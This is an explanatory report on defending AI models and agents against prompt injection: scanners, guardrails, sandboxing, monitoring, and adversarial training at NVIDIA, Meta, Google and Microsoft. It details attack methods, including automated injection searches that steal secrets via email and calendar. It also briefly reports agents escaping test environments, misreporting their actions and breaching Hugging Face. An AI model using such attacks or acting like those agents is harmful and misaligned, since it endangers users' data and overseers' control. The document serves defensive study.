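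garak has had contributors from outside NVIDIA from the start. The 2024 paper includes an author from the security company Vijil, and users can choose to upload the weaknesses they find to AVID, the public database of AI vulnerabilities. Counterfit had outside testers before its release, and a researcher at Airbus welcomed it publicly. RAMPART is too new for much evidence of adoption.

Outside use has not made the tools' results comparable. A success rate depends on the prompts, the judge, the number of attempts and the tool's version, all of which differ between garak and PyRIT. Derczynski and colleagues write that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and a failure that matters in one application may not matter in another. Even the summary of a single run can change, because garak can group its results by several lists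 of risks, including OWASP's ten main risks for language models, and each grouping gives a different impression of where the failures are concentrated.

Comparing results from one tool is safer if the version, settings and prompts stay the same. A team can usefully compare garak results from before and after a fix, provided the fix did not also change the kind of answer that garak's detectors misjudge. A low score reveals a weakness, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model is secure because, as NVIDIA points out, developers can train a model to resist the published prompts.

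Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for the judges in these tools. A scanner whose judge fell below the minimum for one type of attack would not count as testing for that attack, however many prompts it had. They also suggested a common platform where developers could submit scanners and compare them on the same tests. Those tests would need regular updates, because scanner developers can tune a judge to a fixed set of labelled answers, just as model developers can train a model on published attacks.

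## Filters and isolation around a model: NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenShell

Tools such as garak and RAMPART show a company where its chatbot or agent fails, but they don't fix the failures. Retraining the model is slow, and a company that rents its model may not be able to do it. It can instead put controls around the model. A guardrail inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks wrong. Isolation limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, whatever the model produces. NVIDIA published NeMo Guardrails in 2023 and OpenShell, which isolates agents, in March 2026.

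### One message through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the language model. Developers write its rules, which NVIDIA calls rails, partly in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes five types of rail. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions from its personnel documents, and an employee asks how much leave new parents get.

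1. Input rails check the employee's message. They can reject it, which ends the process, or change it, for example by masking personal data.
2. Dialogue rails determine what happens next. The software finds the most similar example messages that the developers wrote and asks the language model to label the new message in the same style, perhaps as "ask about parental leave". If the developers wrote a path for that label, the software follows it. If not, the model proposes the next step.
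3. Retrieval rails check the passages that the software fetched from the documents. They can drop or edit a passage before the model reads it.
4. Execution rails check any calls to other programs, such as a tool for booking leave, and what those programs return.
5. Output rails check the answer before the employee sees it, and can block or edit it.

Developers can also use dialogue rails to prescribe a reply, such as a fixed refusal for political questions, but a model still classifies each question as political or not.

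Input rails check what the user types, so they miss an instruction hidden in an email. The instruction arrives through retrieval or a tool, and only the rails at those points can stop it before the model reads it. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common.

### What the rails catch and what they cost

MITRE's catalogue recommends NeMo Guardrails without giving any success rates, but NVIDIA has published some. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, tested two moderation rails, each of which puts a yes-or-no question to a language model. The input rail asks whether the message would make a model break its moderation policies. The output rail asks whether the answer is legal, ethical and harmless. The researchers used 100 harmful prompts that had worked well against earlier models and 100 genuine requests, with two OpenAI models:

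| Model | Rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | none | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | input and output | about 99% | 2% |

The rails made a large difference to the weaker model. With the stronger one, they stopped about six more harmful prompts than the model did alone and wrongly blocked two genuine requests. Half of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than most chatbots receive. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would mean about 330 wrongly blocked requests for each additional harmful one stopped. That estimate is rough because the 2% rate of wrongly blocked requests is based on just two cases.

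The dialogue rails also roughly tripled the time and cost of an answer, because they called the model three times in a row to label the message, choose the next step and write the reply. NVIDIA has since added an option that does all three in one call. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

For a later test, NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, the company wrote 215 interactions with a company chatbot and added specialised safeguard models one at a time:

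| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| With jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| With topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

The 75% in the first row presumably reflects the chatbot's own refusals, since its developers had already given it instructions. Adding all three checks cut missed violations from 25% to about 1% and increased the response time by half a second. Topic control gave the largest gain, so many of the violations were probably off-topic questions rather than attacks. The results do not include how many legitimate requests the checks blocked.

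Neither test used adaptive attacks, so these figures are best-case estimates. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the toolkit is part of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, and customers can use it without an NVIDIA subscription. They can also use it to check a retrieved document or a tool's output without asking the model for an answer.

### Meta's detector and its check on the agent's reasoning

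Meta built its own guardrail software for agents, LlamaFirewall, and uses it in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences against prompt injection and a scanner for insecure code that a model writes.

The first defence, Prompt Guard 2, is a small classifier that checks user messages and tool outputs for explicit jailbreak wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Its predecessor was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user had asked for. On Meta's private English test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. At that threshold, an agent that read 50 harmless web pages would have a 39% chance of at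 least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

The second defence, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to judge, after each action the agent takes, whether that action serves the user's request. The model receives the request, a record of the agent's steps and the latest action. Meta leaves raw tool outputs out of the record so that injected text is less likely to mislead this model too. The checks are slow; two in a published example took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

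Meta tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with matching attacks, using recordings of ten models:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Using both defences stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded without them, but also about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. Prompt Guard alone missed 43% of those attacks and AlignmentCheck alone missed 16%. If their misses were unrelated, only 7% of the attacks would have got past both, for a success rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was 1.75%, so attacks that got past one filter were somewhat more likely to get past the other, and an attacker who knew about both filters would look for attacks that evade both.

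Attacks could also succeed more often in practice than in Meta's test. The recordings contained only one type of attack, which was not designed to get past these filters. Meta also counted an attack as stopped if either filter raised an alarm at any point in the recording, even though an alarm in a live system is too late once the agent has sent the email.

### Four recurring faults in agents

In July 2026 NVIDIA's AI red team published its findings from six months of attacking agents, which ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four faults that recurred whatever software the developers had used:

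- The agent did not restrict who could use it. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited which outside addresses the agent could contact.
- Passwords and access keys were in plain text where the agent could read them.

All four are ordinary security problems, the kind that practitioners named most often in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

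The most common protection the red team met was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its inputs or outputs. The team considers both unreliable as a first defence because they depend on language models, whose behaviour varies. It recommends starting with deterministic controls, which make the same decision every time. For example, an agent should have no more permissions than the person using it and should connect only to addresses on an approved list. Network limits made the team's attacks slower and less reliable but did not protect credentials the agent could already read, so the team advises keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.

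The post does not give the number of agents tested or the share with each fault, so it is an expert judgement and not a measurement. It also recommends OpenShell and the general-purpose container software Docker for isolating agents, and NVIDIA has an interest in promoting its own product.

### Why keep the filters

The red team's advice is compatible with using NeMo Guardrails, even though the toolkit's 2023 moderation rails are the kind of model-based judge that the team distrusts. The team objects to model-based checks as the *first* line of defence, and Rebedea and colleagues had already warned against using the toolkit alone. Developers can also write execution rails as ordinary Python code that gives the same result every time.

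Filters can also catch harmful content that permissions can't block. A support chatbot with no tools has no permissions to remove, but it can still insult a customer or give dangerous advice, and only a content check would detect that. An agent allowed to message customers could send them something offensive without breaking an access rule.

Isolation holds up better than filtering against repeated attempts. Someone who keeps trying will probably get past a filter eventually, while a blocked network connection should still be blocked on the 300th attempt. It therefore makes sense to limit the possible damage with permissions first, then use filters to reduce how often an attack or a bad answer gets through. Filters also cause delay and false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether they are worthwhile when a vendor publishes only the detection rate.

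### OpenShell: rules the agent cannot change

OpenShell is a runtime, the software in which an agent runs. A company might use it, for example, to run an agent that reads bug reports and drafts fixes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the runtime's main parts.

1. The company writes a policy that lists the files and network services the task requires. OpenShell denies access to everything else.
2. The gateway, which manages all the company's agents, starts this one in a sandbox, a closed environment on the computer. The core of the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, which also cover any code the agent writes and any program it starts.
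3. When the agent contacts the bug tracker, the request goes through a supervisor, a program outside the agent's own process. The supervisor can let the agent read a report but stop it from changing one, even if both requests use the same interface.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor inserts the real password or key. The agent never holds it.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report, and the agent obeys it and tries to send the company's code to an unknown address. The supervisor blocks the request because the address is not in the policy. The supervisor does not have to recognise the attack, and nothing the model writes can change the policy. NVIDIA compares this to a web browser, which keeps each page in its own tab so a malicious page cannot reach the rest of the computer.

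When an agent asks for more access, someone has to decide whether to grant it. OpenShell's policy prover helps by using formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within limits the company has set. If it does not, the prover identifies an action that would exceed them. The proof covers only the written policy, so the company may still have chosen poor limits, or bugs in the software may keep it from enforcing them.

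An early NVIDIA description of OpenShell overstated its protection by claiming that even a compromised agent could not leak private data. A useful agent usually has to send data somewhere. If an email assistant may write to anyone, a hijacked one can forward private mail to a stranger without breaking the policy. Limiting it to company addresses would stop this, but then the assistant could not answer customers. Telling a legitimate message from a leak requires knowing where its contents came from, which information-flow control aims to track. NVIDIA's descriptions of OpenShell also don't include an attack success rate or a measure of how many legitimate tasks the restrictions prevent.

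### Sentry and the Hugging Face claim

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a system called Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) said that agents at several leading AI laboratories had recently broken out of test environments, and some had misreported what they did.

Sentry monitors agents from BlueField-4, a separate NVIDIA chip that handles network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, the chip sits on the path between the agent and its model, so Sentry can observe the agent and cut it off. A flaw in the main computer's software would not necessarily disable Sentry. Sentry requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). NVIDIA promises to contain an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*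 found few details about what that means.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site that NVIDIA later agreed to buy. Reuters' *Nvidia releases safety software tools to stop AI agents from misbehaving* quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that NVIDIA's platform "could have stopped the breach" if laboratories had been using it to evaluate models.

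This is plausible, because an agent that cannot connect to Hugging Face cannot attack it. But Reuters reports no test of the claim, and NVIDIA sells the hardware. The outcome would also have depended on the policy. Evaluators who test hacking skills have to let an agent attack something, and a badly written policy could have left a route to the internet open.

### Who uses OpenShell and who controls it

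SecurityBrief's *Nvidia unveils tools for enterprise AI agents* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the business-software companies SAP and ServiceNow had built OpenShell into their products, the chip-design company Cadence was using it to secure an agent, and Red Hat was contributing code. OpenShell was then still in early preview. By October more companies were involved, though their commitments were weaker. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) reported that eleven companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, were adding support to their security products, while the banks BBVA and Santander were exploring the wider design. These announcements do not show how many agents run in OpenShell.

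NVIDIA had published OpenShell under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change the code but doesn't give other companies a say in the main version. A competitor could make its own copy, but two diverging copies would be less useful as a common base. HotHardware noticed that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were missing from the September partner list, and attributed this to competition with NVIDIA over chips. Intel's absence may mean less, since Reuters reported that NVIDIA was working with Intel to make the system run on Intel's processors.

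NVIDIA gave up sole control of OpenShell in November 2026, when the Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted it as a Sandbox project (CNCF, 2026). Sandbox is the foundation's entry stage and is unrelated to agent sandboxes. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many computers. According to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026), the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reported that NVIDIA and Google, which had not been on the September list, were also connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led system for running agents on Kubernetes.

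The donation may not change much by itself, since IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still relied on an IBM engineer and DARPA's money after it moved to a foundation. OpenShell will depend less on NVIDIA if companies such as Red Hat and Google pay engineers to maintain it. Sentry ran only on NVIDIA's servers at launch, so a company that wants the hardware layer still depends on NVIDIA.

Sharing a program also doesn't make it a standard. For OpenShell's policies to become one, a competitor's runtime would have to enforce them in the same way, and there would have to be a conformance test to check that it did.

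## Training models to ignore injected instructions: Google's Gemini and Meta's SecAlign

Filters and sandboxes don't change the model, so when an attack gets past them, it can only be stopped if the model ignores the injected instructions. Google DeepMind and Meta have both tried to teach models to do this by training them on examples of such instructions. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 and described the results in the May 2025 report by Shi and colleagues. Meta worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on a method called SecAlign and later released trained models that anyone can download.

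### One injection for many victims

The attacker in Shi and colleagues' threat model needs one planted text that works on many people, whatever their secrets. In slightly simplified notation, the best such text is:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{u,\,d}\left[A\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\right]$$

$x$ is the planted text, $u$ is the user's side of the conversation and $d$ is the secret, such as a passport number. $M$ is what the model outputs when given all three. $A$ equals 1 if that output calls the function the attacker wants, with the secret in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over users and secrets, so the value for a given text is the share of victims whose secret it would steal.

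To compute this average, an attacker would need to know what real users have told their assistants, so Google approximated it with 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario and held back 500 of them for testing. The email scenario is the one described earlier, and in the calendar scenario the agent has to write the secret into the description of an event that the attacker has shared with the user.

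### Automated attackers

Google's researchers found their first successful injections by hand, but new versions of Gemini appeared too quickly for people to keep testing them that way. Google now runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions. The report describes three that search for a strong injection:

- In Actor-Critic, one model writes an injection and Gemini returns the probability that it would obey. A second model uses that number to suggest improvements.
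- Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random fragments of text to the end. It keeps the fragments that raise the probability of success, so the result often ends in gibberish.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) sees only Gemini's answers. It counts how many characters separate each answer from the function call it wants, and develops the injections that come closest.

A fourth, Linear Generation, takes injections that have worked and writes thousands of variations.

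In all twelve scenarios tested on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one of the three searches found a text that worked on more than 70% of the held-out conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to make. Even randomly dropping vowels and changing capital letters raised the success rate of a crude injection from 4% to 32% within 100 steps. These tests covered only the model, not the further protections around it in Google's products.

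### Eight defences, attacked twice

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. They tested each defence first with injections developed against the undefended model, which is a static test, and then by repeating the search for injections with the defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate of the three attacks in stealing a passport number through the calendar.

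| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | describes injections and shows how to respond, before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | marks the retrieved text throughout and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
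| Perplexity filter | blocks text that is statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | asks the same model whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data check | asks another model whether the answer obeys the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-request check | asks another model whether the answer fits the user's request, without showing it the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

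The adaptive attack did worse than the static one against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data check. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the adaptive attack's search poor feedback, much as some image defences hid their gradients. An attacker could still use the static attack, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of how weak a defence is. By that measure, only the warning and the user-request check did well, and the other six defences let through about two thirds of attacks or more.

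An instruction's position in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time when a description of prompt injection came at the start of the prompt, and 63.4% of the time when the same description came after the email.

Both of the better defences have problems. The warning tells the model never to reveal private information, but a user may want the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The user-request check works much like Meta's AlignmentCheck, and the attacks here were easy for it to detect because each required a single, obviously irrelevant action. The researchers think the warning and the classifiers are probably too specialised for this simple setting and may fail against attacks with several steps.

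Classifiers can also be unusable because they flag too much harmless text. On Gemini 1.5, the retrieved-data check wrongly flagged 82.1% of harmless summaries with Flash and 31.1% with Pro. Shi and colleagues attribute these errors to the test material, which was ordinary spam, and to the classifier, which Google had tuned to detect offensive content.

### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

The training data came from the same attacks:

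1. The researchers generated varied conversations, with different tools, topics and secrets.
2. They ran the three searches to find injections that worked, and used Linear Generation to turn these into many thousands.
3. For each successful injection, they needed an example of the right behaviour. They ran the model again with the warning in place and kept the answers in which the attack failed. The user-request check then removed any answer that did not do what the user had asked.
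4. They trained Gemini to produce those answers when it read the injections without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and so does not need the written answers.

The researchers had the model itself write the correct answers used in training, so that training would change its ordinary style as little as possible. They included the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool to see whether what the model learned would carry over to a tool it hadn't trained on.

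They then ran new searches against the trained model, with no other defences:

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The report summarises this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average includes attacks that a sensible attacker would no longer use. The best attack by email still succeeds more than half the time, and training made almost no difference to the best attack in the calendar scenario, which the training data did not cover.

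In a static test, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

### Testing Google's lessons against its data

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not harm a model's other abilities. They cite an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and matched other leading models. This shows that Google could train against attacks and still release a competitive model. It doesn't show how much, if at all, the training weakened the model's other abilities, because they compared it with rival models and not with the same Gemini trained without the attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) repeated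 in its public summary that the training had no significant effect on normal tasks.

The data also strongly suggest that training alone is not enough. When the researchers added the warning to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was already down to 10.8% on the older model, which had not had this training. In this scenario, then, the warning provided most of the protection, and training lowered the success rate by only a few more points.

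A 6.2% success rate is still high when an attacker can send the same text to many people. If 10,000 people asked their assistants about the same malicious calendar invitation, with a passport number in each conversation, about 620 would have the number stolen. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar objection to Google's earlier account of its automated attacks, arguing that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless because attackers look for the ones that get through. That goes too far for a mass attack, where stopping 99% of the thefts protects 99% of the victims, but it is fair when an attacker can keep trying against one valuable target.

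Google has tested successive Gemini models since early 2024, and its report concludes that more capable models are not automatically safer, because robustness did not improve with ability and occasionally got worse. The published figures show that every undefended version was easy to attack, but the broader claim is harder to check because the researchers did not run the same test on all versions. Meta's work provides better evidence.

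### SecAlign: two channels and a preference

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's prompt with special markers, one before the trusted instruction and another before the data. The application puts an email or a web page in the data part, where an attacker can write anything except the real markers. The markers alone do little, so the model has to learn to follow instructions only from the trusted part.

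The researchers built the training examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. In one case, they took a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime and added an unrelated question from another example, "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of its data. The wanted answer is the Python function, and the unwanted one is that dinosaurs are extinct, which the collection already contained as the correct reply to the other question. A program can therefore make thousands of examples without anyone labelling them. In a tenth of the examples, the data also contained a fake reply and a fake new instruction, to imitate attackers who forge the markers.

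Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a common method for teaching models to prefer one kind of answer to another. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection, $y_w$ is the wanted answer and $y_l$ is the unwanted one. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that it gave before training, so $r$ measures how much more likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here 0.1, sets the scale. The loss falls as the wanted answer gains on the unwanted one, and the comparison with the old model discourages needless changes.

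StruQ, an earlier method from Berkeley, only made the wanted answer more likely. That is enough for a classifier with ten labels, because raising the probability of one label lowers the others. But a language model can produce so many answers that raising the probability of one has little effect on the probability of obeying the injection. In the researchers' tests, the average log-probability of the unwanted answer was about −140 after StruQ and about −300 after SecAlign.

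They tested two small open models with 208 prompts, each containing an injected order to print the word "Hacked". An attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. Simple attacks failed every time against SecAlign. The strongest attacks, which used the models' weights to search for an effective text, gave these results:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
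| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not lower either model's score on a test of general helpfulness. It is not adversarial training in the strict sense that Nasr and colleagues insist on, because the researchers prepared simple attacks in advance instead of searching for new ones during training. The search was too slow for that, taking over 30 minutes per example.

### Meta's larger model

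The same group later tried SecAlign on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and on agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports a serious flaw that the earlier tests had missed. After training, the model completed 6.2% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta also used for LlamaFirewall, down from 59.8% before.

The injected instruction had almost always come last in the training data, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last. In an agent's first step, the user's request comes last, so when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the trained model returned an empty answer. The researchers fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the start of the input data. They also replaced the old dataset's answers with answers the model had written before training, much as Google had done.

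| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The original SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo attacks means little because the agent did almost nothing at all. The jump to 84.5% of tasks completed is also misleading, because training happened to fix two faults of this particular model, which often failed to call a tool or called it in a loop. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered the share of completed tasks by one or two percentage points. This result supports Google's claim about performance better than Google's own figures do, because it compares each model before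 and after training.

The last row of the table matters most for security. It shows that an attacker who can see the model's weights still succeeds almost half the time on instruction-following tasks, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved. Later attackers using other search methods also got past the model.

Meta's results also support Google's claim that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Before any defensive training, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 43.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, and 3.4% of the attacks on it succeeded. The larger Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% of the tasks, and 26.7% of the attacks succeeded. The smaller model probably failed to carry out many of the attackers' instructions for the same reasons it failed at the user's tasks. After Meta-SecAlign training, the attack success rates were 0.7% for the smaller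 model and 2.2% for the larger one.

The researchers tested whether training a model to disregard instructions in data made it worse at handling ordinary text that contains them. They asked the 70B model to reword sentences that were commands, without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time with the training and 19.8% without it.

### What others can do with the weights

Meta released the weights of an 8B and a 70B model, which companies can use commercially, along with the training and testing code. The defence adds no delay because it is part of the model. Companies can also adjust the strength of the defence without retraining the model, giving up a little usefulness for more security.

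Researchers can attack Meta's SecAlign models with full access, which they don't have to Gemini. The search that produced the 47.1% figure needs the weights, which are public, so outsiders can reproduce the result and try to beat it. Members of the SecAlign group have since used injections hidden in images to get past a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta's recipe. Full access also helps criminals prepare attacks against anyone who uses the models.

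The method works only if the application labels untrusted text correctly. It can't help when an agent has to decide which of several documents to obey. The researchers have not tested attacks that spread instructions over several messages.

### Gemini in 2026

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, from June 2025, described five protections in addition to Gemini 2.5's training. Classifiers scan content for injections, and extra instructions keep the model on the user's task. Gemini also removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm some actions and notifies the user when it has blocked an attack.

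Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google keeps its defenses against injected instructions up to date. Google collects new attacks from its own red teams, automated searches, public reports and outsiders rewarded for finding flaws. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack, and a program generates variations that Google uses to retrain its classifiers and Gemini. Fixed rules, such as which tools an agent may use one after another, are quicker to change and protect users until retraining is finished. Google tests each improvement by attacking apps such as Gmail with and without it. Gavish says that attacks now succeed less often, but gives no figures.

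Chen and colleagues provide some outside numbers from static tests, which don't include adaptive attacks. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025. The newer model did hardly better on SEP, a test of whether models obey instructions inside text they are processing, with rates of 76.9% for Flash and 74.6% for Pro. Flash is Google's smaller, faster line, so part of the difference may come from model size.

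People who adapt their attacks can still get past these defenses. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan designed with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and with laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 leading models tested.

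### Injections on the public web

Few attackers are that determined yet, judging by a study that Google published in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. They used Gemini to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were harmless articles and research papers about prompt injection.

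The real injections were mostly pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also describes growing tension between websites and the automated systems that read them. Google found a few attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete every file on the reader's computer, which it thought unlikely to work.

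Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a rate that would triple the number in a year if it continued. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be only a handful of pages. The search would also miss unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, the route that Google's own tests of Gemini use.

For now, the 18% success rate of recycled attacks against Gemini 2.5 is probably closer to what its users face than the 94.6% success rate of attacks found by a fresh search. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because criminals can use agents to automate them. A search like the ones in Google's tests already costs less than $10.

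## Microsoft's Spotlighting, and how defences fared against attackers who adapted

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change the text they send it. Spotlighting, which Microsoft published in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. In Microsoft's first tests, attacks against it had success rates close to zero. Shi and colleagues later tried a version of it on Gemini 2.0, and their best adaptive attack succeeded 82.4% of the time.

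### One sentence, marked three ways

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms of the method. Suppose an assistant has to summarise an email that reads "Lunch is at noon." A program changes the text before the model receives it:

| Form | What the model receives | What the developer tells the model |
|---|---|---|
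| Delimiting | `<<Lunch is at noon.>>` | The email is between these symbols |
| Datamarking | `Lunch^is^at^noon.` | The email has this character between all its words |
| Encoding | `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` | The email is in Base64, so decode it to do the task |

In each form, the developer also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of a document, while datamarking repeats a marker throughout, even in a long document. Encoding makes the whole document look different from the instructions.

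Hines and colleagues assume that the attacker has read the developer's instructions. An attacker who knows the delimiters can copy them, so Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has $k$ characters, each from a set of $N$, the attacker's chance of guessing it is $1/N^k$. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million. They also suggest placing the markers at random positions, because text without spaces would otherwise have none. For encoding, they suggest Base64 instead of simple letter-substitution ciphers, which an attacker could exploit.

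Microsoft's researchers compare prompt injection to a problem in early telephone networks, which carried routing tones on the same line as people's voices. Hackers imitated the tones to make free calls, and the networks eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Spotlighting makes the two look different but doesn't give the model a separate channel for instructions.

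### What Microsoft first measured

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely, so a summary that merely mentioned the instruction counted as a failure.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded when the model was summarising unmarked documents. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking worked better on two other OpenAI models, where the question-answering rate was 1.0% for GPT-4 and zero for the older text-davinci-003.

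According to the paper's summary, Spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding got below 2%, and the model's mistakes in decoding badly damaged its performance on ordinary tasks. The researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4, so no setting they recommended for GPT-3.5 Turbo got below 2%. Datamarking did no measurable harm to ordinary tasks, but it let more attacks through.

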